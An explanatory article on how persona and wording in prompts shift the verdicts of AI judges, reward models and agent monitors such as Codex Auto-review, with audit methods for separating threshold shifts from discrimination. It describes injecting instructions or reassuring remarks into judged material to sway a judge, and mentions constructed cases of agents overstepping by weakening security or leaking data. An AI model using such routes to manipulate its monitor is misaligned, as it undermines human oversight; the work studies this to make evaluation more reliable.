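# How persona instructions change the verdicts of AI judges, reward models and monitors

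## AI judges, reward models and monitors, and who can tell them what role to play

An AI judge is a language model (a program trained to predict text) that someone has prompted to grade, compare or classify the output of a person or another model. Developers use judges because models now produce answers, code and actions much faster than people can check them. Reward models and monitors also evaluate output, but with more direct consequences. A reward model scores answers during training, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A monitor watches an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) and flags or blocks the actions it classifies as harmful.

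AI judges, reward models and monitors all take in text and output a verdict. The text usually contains more than the item being judged. Often it includes a persona instruction, which is a sentence or paragraph describing who the judge is or what attitude it should take, such as an impartial judge, a strict examiner or a security reviewer. The same answer may get a different verdict under a different persona, so anyone who relies on the verdict has reason to care how large that effect is and who can cause it.

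### One example of each

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on AI judges that can decline to rule, uses a short system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to have the model act as an impartial judge and decide whether a candidate answer is true or false. In the sample case that shows the expected output, the question is the capital of France, the candidate answer is Paris, and the decision is "True" with one line of explanation.

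*RRC* (2026) defines a reward model in the standard way, as a function $r(x, y)$ where $x is the input and $y$ the response. Suppose $x$ is a request to explain a tax form, and there are two candidate explanations. A discriminative reward model runs the request and each explanation through a language model, then converts the last layer's internal representation to a single number, perhaps 2.1 for the clear explanation and 0.4 for the muddled one. A generative reward model writes its judgment in words, and the training signal is taken from that text. It therefore has an obvious place for a persona, as a judge does, whereas a discriminative model has no separate slot for one, though an operator could still put a persona into $x$.

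The monitor example comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask permission to do anything outside it, such as making a blocked network request. Since April 2026 users have been able to let a separate agent, Auto-review, answer these requests for them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use within OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Anthropic routes its own coding agent's actions through a comparable classifier, which is now the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default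 in Claude Code*.

### What a judge's prompt contains

*P3* (2025), a paper on improving prompts automatically, contains a fuller judge prompt with five parts. In the table, the operator is the party that deploys the judge and writes its instructions, and the evaluated party is the person or model whose work the judge assesses.

| Part | What this prompt contains | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
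| Persona instruction | A request to act as an impartial judge | Operator |
| Criteria | Correctness: compare the final answer with the reference, then check the reasoning | Operator |
| Reference answer | A known answer to the question | Operator, or whoever built the question set |
| Judged material | An AI assistant's answer | Evaluated party |
| Output format | An explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 between two tags | Operator |

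The system prompt contains the persona, the criteria and the format. The user message that follows contains the question, the reference answer and the answer being judged, so the evaluated party's text appears in the same message as material the judge is supposed to trust.

Operators vary this recipe. The judge in the Paris example has no reference answer and must rely on its own knowledge. Another template, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), puts markers around the judged output and tells the judge to treat everything between them as the output. It also warns that the output may be an attempt to manipulate the judge into giving a high score, and asks for a very low score if so. The judge replies with a single digit from 0 to 9.

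A monitor's prompt has roughly the same parts. For Auto-review, the criteria are a written policy on what to block, and the judged material is a proposed action together with a compact transcript of the session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. More parties contribute to this prompt than to the prompt of a judge that marks exam answers. OpenAI publishes a default policy, a company can replace one section of it, and an individual user can set a local policy, though the company's takes precedence if the two conflict. The agent under review wrote some of the transcript, and a tool result may contain text from a stranger's web page.

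Persona instructions are common well beyond judging. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), in which over 90% contain instructions about role or identity. Most of the text in system prompts is operational, though. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors and found mainly operational specification, with much less about values or refusals. An operator who begins a judge's prompt with a persona is following common practice and may never have considered how it affects the scores.

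### Three routes to the verdict, and the access each needs

A chat model receives its input as a list of messages, each with a role marker that labels its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists five roles: system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever builds the application), user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool (the output of a program). When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. The application, not the model, sets the markers.

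The most direct way to give a judge a role is to write it into the system or developer message, or into the scoring rubric. This requires permission to edit those texts, which operators have and evaluated parties normally don't. For example, a student can't open the prompt of the judge that marks their essay, and neither can a model whose answers are scored by a reward model. But the operator may be more than one person. With Auto-review, the person whose agent is under review may also have written part of the reviewer's policy. Many people edit rubrics too. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes work in which changes to a rubric's wording alone shifted a judge's preferences in a target area while its results on the validation benchmark stayed good. Making such edits requires no access to the model or its training data.

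The layout of a conversation can also imply a role that no sentence assigns. Suppose a model proposes a code change and the software then asks, in the same conversation, how risky the change is. Because the change is in an assistant message, the layout implies that the model is reviewing its own work. That implication disappears if the software pastes the change into a user message in a new conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case implicit attribution and distinguishes it from explicit attribution, where the prompt states who the author was. In its experiments, implicit attribution made ratings more favourable, but explicit attribution alone did not.

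The operator again controls the layout, because its software assembles the messages. Unlike a written persona, a layout can influence the judge without anyone intending it to. A developer who adds a "now check your work" step has chosen a layout, probably without thinking of it as an instruction to the judge. An assistant marker doesn't prove that the model wrote a message, since OpenAI lets developers send assistant messages that the model never produced. The party being evaluated usually can't move its work from one kind of message to another. But when a model reviews its own actions in the conversation where it took them, the favourable layout arises automatically.

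The remaining route is through the judged material, and it is open to every evaluated party because it requires only the ability to submit work. The text might contain an outright instruction to the judge, which security researchers call prompt injection, or something milder, such as a remark that an expert has already checked the answer. Under the *Model Spec*'s ranking, a quoted answer has no authority, so a model that followed the ranking perfectly would ignore any instruction inside it. The ranking only helps if the model can tell where the quotation begins and ends. The prompt in *P3* labels the judged answer but doesn't mark where it ends, and the prompt is in a user message, where plain unquoted text does count as an instruction. A milder remark is harder to rule out because it gives no order and is part of what the judge has to read.

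### How a persona instruction acts on the model

Al Masoud and colleagues write a judge as a function,

$$R = P_\theta(X, C),$$

where $X$ is the item or items under judgment, $C$ is the context, $\theta$ stands for the model's fixed parameters and $R$ is the verdict. With one item in $X$ the judge gives a score, with two it makes a comparison, and with more it produces a ranking. The persona belongs to $C$, along with the criteria and any sample cases. Nothing in the formula keeps $R$ constant when $C$ changes and $X$ does not.

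A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it. The words of the persona are among those earlier tokens, so they affect the verdict just as the judged answer does. In the simplest scheme, the judge assigns a score $S_\theta(y \mid x, C)$ to each possible verdict $y$ on an item $x$ and returns the verdict with the highest score. Replacing one persona with another changes all these scores a little, but the verdict changes only if a different $y$ now has the highest score. Other things being equal, personas are likely to matter most for items where the scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" were already close.

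The usual explanation for why a few words about identity have a systematic effect starts with training. A model that has learned to continue all sorts of text has also learned to continue the speech of many kinds of character, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, its default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, collected 1,200 answers per role, and averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. This gave them a direction, in a space with thousands of dimensions, for each role the model played convincingly enough.

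The main axis of variation among these directions ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles close to the default assistant, such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant". When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other personas more fully, so the axis has some causal influence on behaviour. This suggests that telling a judge "you are an impartial evaluator" moves it fairly little from the default. Telling it to be a zealot would move it much further, since "zealot" was among the roles least similar to the default in two of the three models. Lu and colleagues did not test verdicts, so any effect on them is a guess from the geometry of roles.

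Sampedro Mazon and colleagues asked a more basic question: when a system prompt assigns an occupation, is there a stable thing inside the model that corresponds to it? They used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six occupations. The set included two deliberately similar roles, a lawyer who handles mergers and a professor of corporations law. Each role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the others. For every question the researchers subtracted the activations under the default prompt from those under the role prompt,

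$$\tilde h = h_{\text{role}} - h_{\text{default}},$$

and combined the differences into one role vector, giving equal weight to questions inside and outside the field. They repeated the whole extraction 30 times per role.

The vectors were very reproducible. Each was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other, and even the lawyer and law professor vectors were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. The vectors were also small, roughly a tenth of the length of a typical activation. The researchers tested their effect by removing the role prompt and adding the vector to the activations while the model wrote. Another model scored the answers, and an answer counted as a success if it was coherent and fully in role. On Qwen, at the setting where the vector worked best, successes rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, while a random vector of the same size made no reliable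 difference. On Llama the best gain was only 7 percentage points, although its vectors had passed the same stability tests, so finding a stable vector for a role evidently doesn't guarantee that adding it will control the model's behaviour.

Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a direction common to all six occupations. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues think this may reflect a general shift that comes with taking on any role, though they did not establish what it is. Injected alone, the common part had little effect on Qwen's success rate (4.4 points, against 16.9 for the part specific to the role). Still, comparisons between "strict examiner" and no persona need care, because some of the difference could come from having any persona at all.

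The study also found that a role prompt often fails to shape answers to questions outside the role's field. Qwen with a role prompt gave fully in-role answers to 80.0% of questions from the role's own field, but only 25.6% of other questions. A model asked to guess which of the six roles had produced an answer was right 94.4% of the time inside the field and 26.4% outside it (chance is 16.7%). Some of this gap is to be expected, since a lawyer answering a question about cooking has no need to sound like a lawyer. But for nearly every role, the activations still identified the occupation on those outside questions, so a role can be present in the model and hardly visible in its answers.

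The prompted role also weakened over conversations of 30 turns. On a scale from 0 to 3, average adherence fell from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in the last five on Qwen, and from 2.44 to 2.11 on Llama. Adding the vector to the prompt did not slow the decline. An operator who runs hundreds of items through one long conversation may therefore end up with a somewhat different judge from the one at the start, so using a new conversation for each item looks safer.

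It is uncertain how far these results apply to judging. The two models are small by current standards, the roles were harmless occupations, and the scores measured how much an answer sounded like the role. A persona could change the wording of a judge's explanation without changing its verdicts, or the reverse. Testing this requires counting the verdicts themselves, especially the wrong ones.

### Two kinds of error, and two reasons for them

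In one case from *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a judge has to accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendation. The user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and modest prices. In one version of the task, the assistant recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive, and one of the customer reviews given to the judge complains about the price. In the other version, it recommends Le Sel, which meets all the conditions.

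If the judge rejects Le Sel, that is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that a judge wrongly flags. If it accepts Chateau West, that is a false negative, and the false negative rate is the share of bad items that it accepts. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other. Trębacz and colleagues report that the monitor Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent overstepped, for instance by weakening security settings or transferring data that nobody meant to share, so its false negative rate on those cases was 9.7%. It also denied 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. That is a fair estimate of its false positive rate only if the users were right to approve them, and Trębacz and colleagues warn in the same post that people sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

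These rates can change because the judge's discrimination changes or because its threshold does. Discrimination is the judge's ability to tell good items from bad ones, and the threshold is how much evidence of a fault it needs before it flags an item. (These are known as sensitivity and criterion in signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that separates them.) A judge with better discrimination can miss fewer bad items and also reject fewer good ones. A threshold shift leaves discrimination unchanged and trades one kind of error for the other. With a lower threshold, the judge catches more bad items but also rejects more good ones. A single accuracy figure mixes the two effects. If an operator adds "be strict" and the judge catches more errors, the catch rate alone can't show whether its discrimination improved or its threshold fell.

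Chen and colleagues gave five models 19 tasks like the restaurant one and varied how elaborately the assistant described its own checking. The false negative rate stayed below 1% throughout. In the most susceptible model, the false positive rate rose from 58% with no description to 96% with the most elaborate one. They interpret this as a shift of the threshold toward rejection. At 96%, the judge rejects nearly everything, so its verdicts carry little information. All five models had the same persona, an independent quality-control reviewer told to remember that the assistant is sometimes wrong. The experiment never varied this persona, so it can't show how much of the initial 58% came from it.

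*Represented but misread* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wording can move a threshold. In its experiment, models decided whether texts were written by an AI. Changing only the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt, from 20% to 80%, moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the models gave the same answer to almost every text under either prompt, which left no room for a shift. Averaged over all 72, the threshold moved by 1.19 units, while discrimination changed by 0.14 on the corresponding scale, in no consistent direction. In 28 comparisons, though, discrimination changed by more than chance would easily explain. On this evidence, a threshold depends on both the model and the prompt, so an operator who has measured it under one prompt can't assume it holds under another. The prompts in this experiment differed in a base rate,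 which is information about the texts that a sensible judge ought to use, whereas a persona instruction such as "You are a strict examiner" contains no information about the item being judged.

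## Measuring a persona's effect apart from the effect of rewording

Suppose an operator runs a judge twice on the same answers, first with a plain instruction and then with a rewritten version that opens by calling the judge a senior safety expert. The share of answers the judge flagged was 5 percentage points higher in the second run. The expert persona may have caused the increase, but the two prompts also differ in length, sentence structure and choice of verbs, and any of those could have changed the verdicts. To interpret the increase, the operator has to know how much the share changes when the prompt is reworded without adding a persona.

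*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tests two prompts that assign roughly the same character. One tells the model it is an impartial judge, and the other asks it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and adds step-by-step instructions. On ten questions with 20 trials each, switching prompts changed how often the judge contradicted itself, and for several questions it changed the majority verdict. The paper concludes that "the judge" means the combination of a model and a prompt.

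### How far rewording moves verdicts by itself

Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing changes, so a fair measurement has to subtract that noise first. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction, and ran each wording twice. Their measure is

$$\Delta \text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}},$$

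where $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share that get the same verdict when the identical prompt runs again. A negative value means that rewording costs agreement beyond the judge's own noise.

Agreement fell by an average of 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Much of the drop for coherence comes from the five-point scale, since collapsing the ratings to "high" and "low" removed 59% of it. Judges from one company tend to share weaknesses, and once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for that, only the coherence and truth results clearly exceeded 2 points, which they had set as the smallest effect that matters. They also note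 that a judge that often changes its verdict on an identical prompt has little agreement left to lose, so a difference near zero can come from noise. They therefore don't interpret results where agreement on the identical prompt is below 90%.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from rewording than *JudgeSense* does. The study used five wordings of each prompt and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across repeated runs of one prompt, but only 0.24 across the five wordings, or 0.40 in the breakdown by task. Human annotators who received the same rewordings scored 0.80. Kappa discounts chance agreement, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. However, the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings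 differed by at most 0.02 across wordings. The study also sorted the rewordings by what had changed, including role framing, and found that no category consistently gave higher agreement.

The best-controlled evidence on safety verdicts comes from Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They rewrote the policy that a judge applies to an AI agent's actions, and kept a rewrite only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the policy's meaning on six points, such as its scope and its exceptions. They then counted the verdicts that flipped after a rewrite and subtracted a baseline, the flips that occur when the same prompt is run again. In three of four small judges, the rewrites flipped 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond that baseline. The most disruptive rewrite only moved the exceptions to the front of the policy, and it reached 9.1% in one model. The fourth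 judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a raw flip rate of 7% to 9%, but 6.8% of its verdicts flipped with no rewrite, so most of those flips can't be attributed to rewording. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, had no flips beyond its baseline.

One objection to this line of research, made by Hua and colleagues and summarised by Bellibatlu and colleagues, is that much reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of rigid answer matching, and that most of it disappears when an AI judge does the scoring. That may well be right about the models being tested, but it doesn't settle how stable the judge is. The judges in *JudgeSense* also chose from a few fixed labels, which leaves little room for matching errors.

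### Zhang's twelve prompts

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested the effects of persona and wording in one experiment. Six target models each answered once every request in HarmBench, a public set of 400 requests for harmful behaviour. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified the answers as harmful or not.

Zhang varied the judge's prompt in two ways. Half the prompts gave the judge an expert persona, such as a senior AI safety evaluator with extensive experience, and the rest only stated the task. Half asked the judge to split each answer into claims and check them one by one, and the rest asked for a single holistic judgment against a rubric. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour. The judge produced 28,812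 judgments, 27,485 of them in a readable format.

The table gives the harmful rate, meaning the share of answers classified as harmful, for one target, DeepSeek V3.

| Condition | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, claim by claim | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Neutral, claim by claim | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Persona, holistic | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Neutral, holistic | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

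A judge's swing is the difference between its highest and lowest results for the same items under different prompts. Here the swing is 24.2 points, from 13.3% to 37.5%. A researcher who compared only one claim-by-claim persona prompt with one claim-by-claim neutral prompt could reach opposite conclusions about the same judge and answers, depending on the wordings used. The persona would seem to lower the harmful rate by 21.8 points with the second persona wording and the third neutral wording, but to raise it by 15.5 points with the third persona wording and the second neutral wording.

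Over all six targets, the persona prompts averaged 11.4% and the neutral ones 12.9%, a difference of 1.5 points. Changing only the wording within a condition moved results by 10.8 points on average. Comparing these two figures somewhat understates the persona's relative effect, because the 10.8 comes from each target's most sensitive condition, and a range across single prompts will usually exceed a difference between averages. Averaging the range over all four conditions still gives about 8.7 points, based on Zhang's published rates. The persona difference comes almost entirely from the claim-by-claim prompts, where it was 2.8 points, compared with 0.3 in the holistic prompts.

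The third wording gave the highest rate in every condition for five of the six targets. Zhang suggests that phrases in the persona wordings lead to different levels of strictness, since the third describes a "seasoned content safety specialist" while the others describe a senior evaluator or an expert. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third neutral wordings contain no job title and their rates are just as high.

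Some targets were much less affected than DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1's harmful rate swung by only 2.1 points, but it never exceeded 5.2%, so it had little room to vary. The ranking of the six models was fairly stable, with DeepSeek V3 last under all 12 prompts, but models with similar rates did change places. GLM-5 looks worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the first claim-by-claim persona prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and better under the first holistic persona prompt (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang drew 1,000 random resamples of the requests to test how robust such rankings are, and in 83.6% of them at least two prompts ranked this pair differently. A developer who wanted either model to look safer could therefore find a reasonable-sounding prompt that produces that result.

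Most of the sensitivity seems to be about copyright. The swing was 39.6 points on the 100 copyright requests and no more than 5.4 in any other category, including 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. Copyright makes up a quarter of the set, so a swing of that size can move the overall rate by about 10 points. Zhang attributes the copyright swing to the fact that people could reasonably disagree about whether these answers are harmful, for instance when a model paraphrases a protected text. This makes the headline figure less alarming for anyone mainly concerned about dangerous information, but a monitor that has to apply a vague company policy may face many cases like the copyright ones.

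Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so the experiment can't show which prompt's verdicts are right. DeepSeek V3's true harmful rate could be close to 13%, close to 37%, or somewhere else. The slightly lower rate under the personas could also mean either fewer false alarms or more missed harm.

### Separating a threshold shift from better discrimination

Labels make it possible to tell whether a persona moved the judge's threshold or improved its discrimination. In an invented example, a monitor gives every action a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 0 for benign actions and 2 for bad ones. Of 10,000 actions, 100 are bad.

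With the threshold at 1, the false positive rate is 15.9%, and by symmetry so is the false negative rate. If a strict persona lowers the threshold to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the false positive rate rises to 30.9% and the false negative rate falls to 6.7%. In the last row of the table, a better prompt instead leaves the threshold at 1 but makes bad actions stand out more, raising their mean score to 2.5.

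| Invented case | Benign actions flagged (of 9,900) | Bad actions missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1,571 | 16 |
| Threshold shift | 3,055 | 7 |
| Better discrimination | 1,571 | 7 |

A test on bad actions alone would give 93 catches in both of the last two rows. In the threshold case, the nine extra catches come with almost 1,500 extra false alarms, or about 160 for each additional bad action caught. The proportion of flags that are correct falls from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 34. There are so many extra false alarms per catch because bad actions are rare, so even a small rise in the false positive rate applies to the 9,900 actions that aren't bad.

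Signal detection theory measures discrimination as

$$d' = z(1 - \text{FNR}) - z(\text{FPR}),$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates and $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies an equivalent formula to 14 judges. In the invented example, $d'$ is $1 - (-1) = 2$ under the original prompt and $1.5 - (-0.5) = 2$ after the threshold shift. With better discrimination it is $1.5 - (-1) = 2.5$. The formula assumes that the two distributions have the same variance. If they don't, a pure threshold shift can also change $d'$, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting a model that allows for unequal variances.

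Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the restaurant experiment from the previous section, Chen and colleagues worked this out for 1,000 items, half of them flawed. A detailed account of the assistant's checking reduced the miss rate from 1.4% to 0% but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. With 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. In the invented monitor example, a miss would have to be about 160 times as harmful, mainly because so few of the actions are bad.

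Some evidence suggests that prompt text changes strictness more readily than discrimination. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort mark 600 answers to hard exam questions. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of detail in the prompt rarely affected it. But detailed prompts lowered leniency, defined as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, by 28.9 points. The accuracy figure is inflated because the judges had the correct answers in front of them and most labels came from the judges' own near-unanimous votes. The leniency figure rests on only about 20 errors per judge. Still, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with older models, found a compatible pattern. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings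 was 0.468 when the prompt only named the quality to assess and 0.469 when it included a full scoring rubric. Correlation ignores a uniform shift in scores, so it is closer to a measure of discrimination than of strictness.

For judges that give ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing:

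$$\log\frac{P_k}{1 - P_k} = a_p\,(q_j - t_{p,k}).$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that item $j$, with underlying quality $q_j$, gets a rating of at least $k$ under prompt $p$, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each prompt has its own discrimination $a_p$ and thresholds $t_{p,k}$, but an item's quality is the same under all prompts. A persona that only made the judge stricter would raise the thresholds and leave $a_p$ unchanged. Choi and colleagues tested typos, line breaks and synonyms, not personas. They consider a more thorough rewrite to be a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test, and adding a persona would presumably count as such a rewrite.

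### What a sound audit of a persona requires

An audit should run the same items under every prompt and keep everything else fixed, including the model version, the randomness setting and the output format. It should then compare verdicts item by item and count the flips in each direction. Comparing only the overall rates can miss changes, because two prompts could each flag 10% of the items but flag mostly different ones. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, GPT-5.4-mini changed 123 of 200 verdicts, and 122 of those went from unsafe to safe. A threshold shift produces one-sided flips like these. If a persona flips many verdicts in both directions, either it is changing which items the judge flags or the judge is noisy. Running each prompt twice helps to distinguish these.

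Studies need to state how they count unreadable replies, because the choice can change the result. Weng and colleagues found that one judge often returned malformed output under the rewritten policies. The excess flip rate was 7.6% with those cases left out and 26.6% with them counted as flips.

Every persona needs several wordings, and so does the neutral prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items can't remove the error caused by disagreement between judges, and the same reasoning applies to disagreement between wordings. Zhang's figures for DeepSeek V3 give a rough idea of how many wordings an audit would need. The standard deviation between wordings within a condition is about 7 points. With six persona wordings and six neutral ones, this variation alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 4 points, while the observed difference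 was only 2 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take more than 100 wordings on each side.

A more efficient method is to write the prompts in pairs that are identical except for the persona sentence, so that most of the wording effect cancels out. Zhang's prompts were not designed this way, but pairing them by their position in the table gives a rough idea of how much this helps. The persona version has the lower rate in five of the six pairs, by 2.1 points on average, and the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. This is only weak evidence of a small effect, because the prompts were paired after the fact.

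The neutral half of each pair should arguably contain some filler, because adding any text can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues inserted irrelevant details into the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly towards unsafe. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that a distracting cue in the prompt reduced the accuracy of one judge of computer code from 77.46% to 62.51%. An audit of a "strict examiner" persona could also include an irrelevant persona, such as a gardener, to estimate roughly how much of the change in verdicts has nothing to do with strictness.

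The items need trustworthy labels, with enough good and bad items to estimate both error rates. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that assess AI agents operating computers. Most judges recognised successful runs well but also accepted many failures, while a smaller, stricter group rejected some real successes. The audit should report items separately when people disagree about the right label. Otherwise a dispute like the one over copyright can dominate the result.

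The report should then give the result for each prompt, the swing, and both error rates. It shouldn't give the swing alone, because the swing tends to grow with the number of prompts tried. A range over 12 wordings will usually be wider than one over three, even if the judge is equally stable. An audit of one judge is also weak evidence about another. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, the sets of flipped verdicts hardly overlapped between models, and the most stable judge under one safety policy was the least stable under a second. An operator who changes the model or the policy therefore has to repeat the audit.

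## Strict and lenient personas when the right answer is known

Zhang had no labels showing which verdicts were right. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested personas on questions with known answers, so they could count every wrong verdict. One persona sharply lowered one judge's accuracy but hardly affected another's, although both judges were given the answer key.

### Six personas and an answer key

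Two language models acting as students each answered 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning, giving 64,824 answers. A program compared each final answer with the known one and labelled it right or wrong. A judge then read the question, the known answer (with a worked solution for the mathematics questions) and the student's answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". In one mode the judge had 10 tokens, enough for only a verdict, and in the other it could reason first for up to 8,192 tokens.

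This test covered sixteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, five of which were also tested with each of six personas. The strict persona is a highly critical academic reviewer who penalises missing steps and lowers the score when uncertain. The lenient one is a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and is forgiving of minor errors. The others are an industry professional who values usable answers, an evaluator who looks only at logic, a safety auditor who checks for invented facts, and a judge of helpfulness. Each persona had a single wording, placed in the system message, and the runs without a persona had no system message.

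The table gives accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that match the program's labels. With this many answers, a difference of more than half a percentage point is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Judge (parameters) | Verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Other four personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (8B) | Short | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 85.44 to 87.08 |
| | Long | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 81.61 to 84.49 |
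| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Short | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 86.69 to 87.75 |
| | Long | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 83.62 to 87.44 |
| Qwen3-4B (4B) | Short | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 88.35 to 89.74 |
| | Long | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 87.84 to 88.01 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Short | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 89.60 to 89.88 |
| | Long | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 86.03 to 87.12 |
| Qwen3-14B (14B) | Short | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 89.32 to 89.37 |
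| | Long | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 87.80 to 88.24 |

On short verdicts, the lenient persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.79% to 76.59%, or about 6,600 more wrong verdicts. Qwen3-14B's accuracy differed by only 0.08 points between its best and worst personas, or about 50 verdicts. The strict persona had the largest effect, on Phi-4-mini. It lowered that judge's accuracy by 1.4 points on short verdicts but by 11.9 points with long reasoning, from 87.61% to 75.70%.

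By contrast, all six personas improved Qwen3-4B's short verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The strict and lenient personas both helped, so strictness can't be the reason. Any system message might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include a neutral one for comparison.

Laddha and colleagues measure robustness as the gap in accuracy between a judge's best and worst personas, and leave out its accuracy with no persona. That figure matters to an operator deciding whether to use a persona at all. Every persona made Phi-4-mini's short verdicts less accurate, so including the no-persona result widens its gap from 1.06 to 1.53 points. Qwen3-14B's gap widens from 0.08 to 0.19 points, which is still tiny.

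### Why the effect differs so much between judges

Laddha and colleagues suggest that under the lenient persona, a weak judge checks whether the attempt is reasonable instead of whether the answer is correct. This fits their report that Llama began to accept wrong answers that had plausible reasoning. But it isn't clear what "weak" means here. Without a persona, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B were slightly more accurate than Llama, though they have about half as many parameters. The lenient persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by only 1.3 points and raised Qwen3-4B's. The logic persona changes the task more explicitly, since it makes factual correctness matter only where it affects logical validity. Yet Llama's short verdicts were slightly better under that persona than with none.

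Another explanation is that the judges resolve contradictory instructions differently. The task prompt, which follows the persona, tells the judge to assess only the final answer and ignore the steps. The strict persona tells it to penalise missing steps, and the lenient persona tells it to give partial credit, which is impossible when the only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect". Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a system message outranks a user message, so a model that followed the persona would arguably be doing as it should. On this view, Llama acted properly, while Qwen3-14B would have failed an operator who wanted lenient marking. The accuracy figures don't show whether a more accurate judge understands the task better or gives less weight to its system message.

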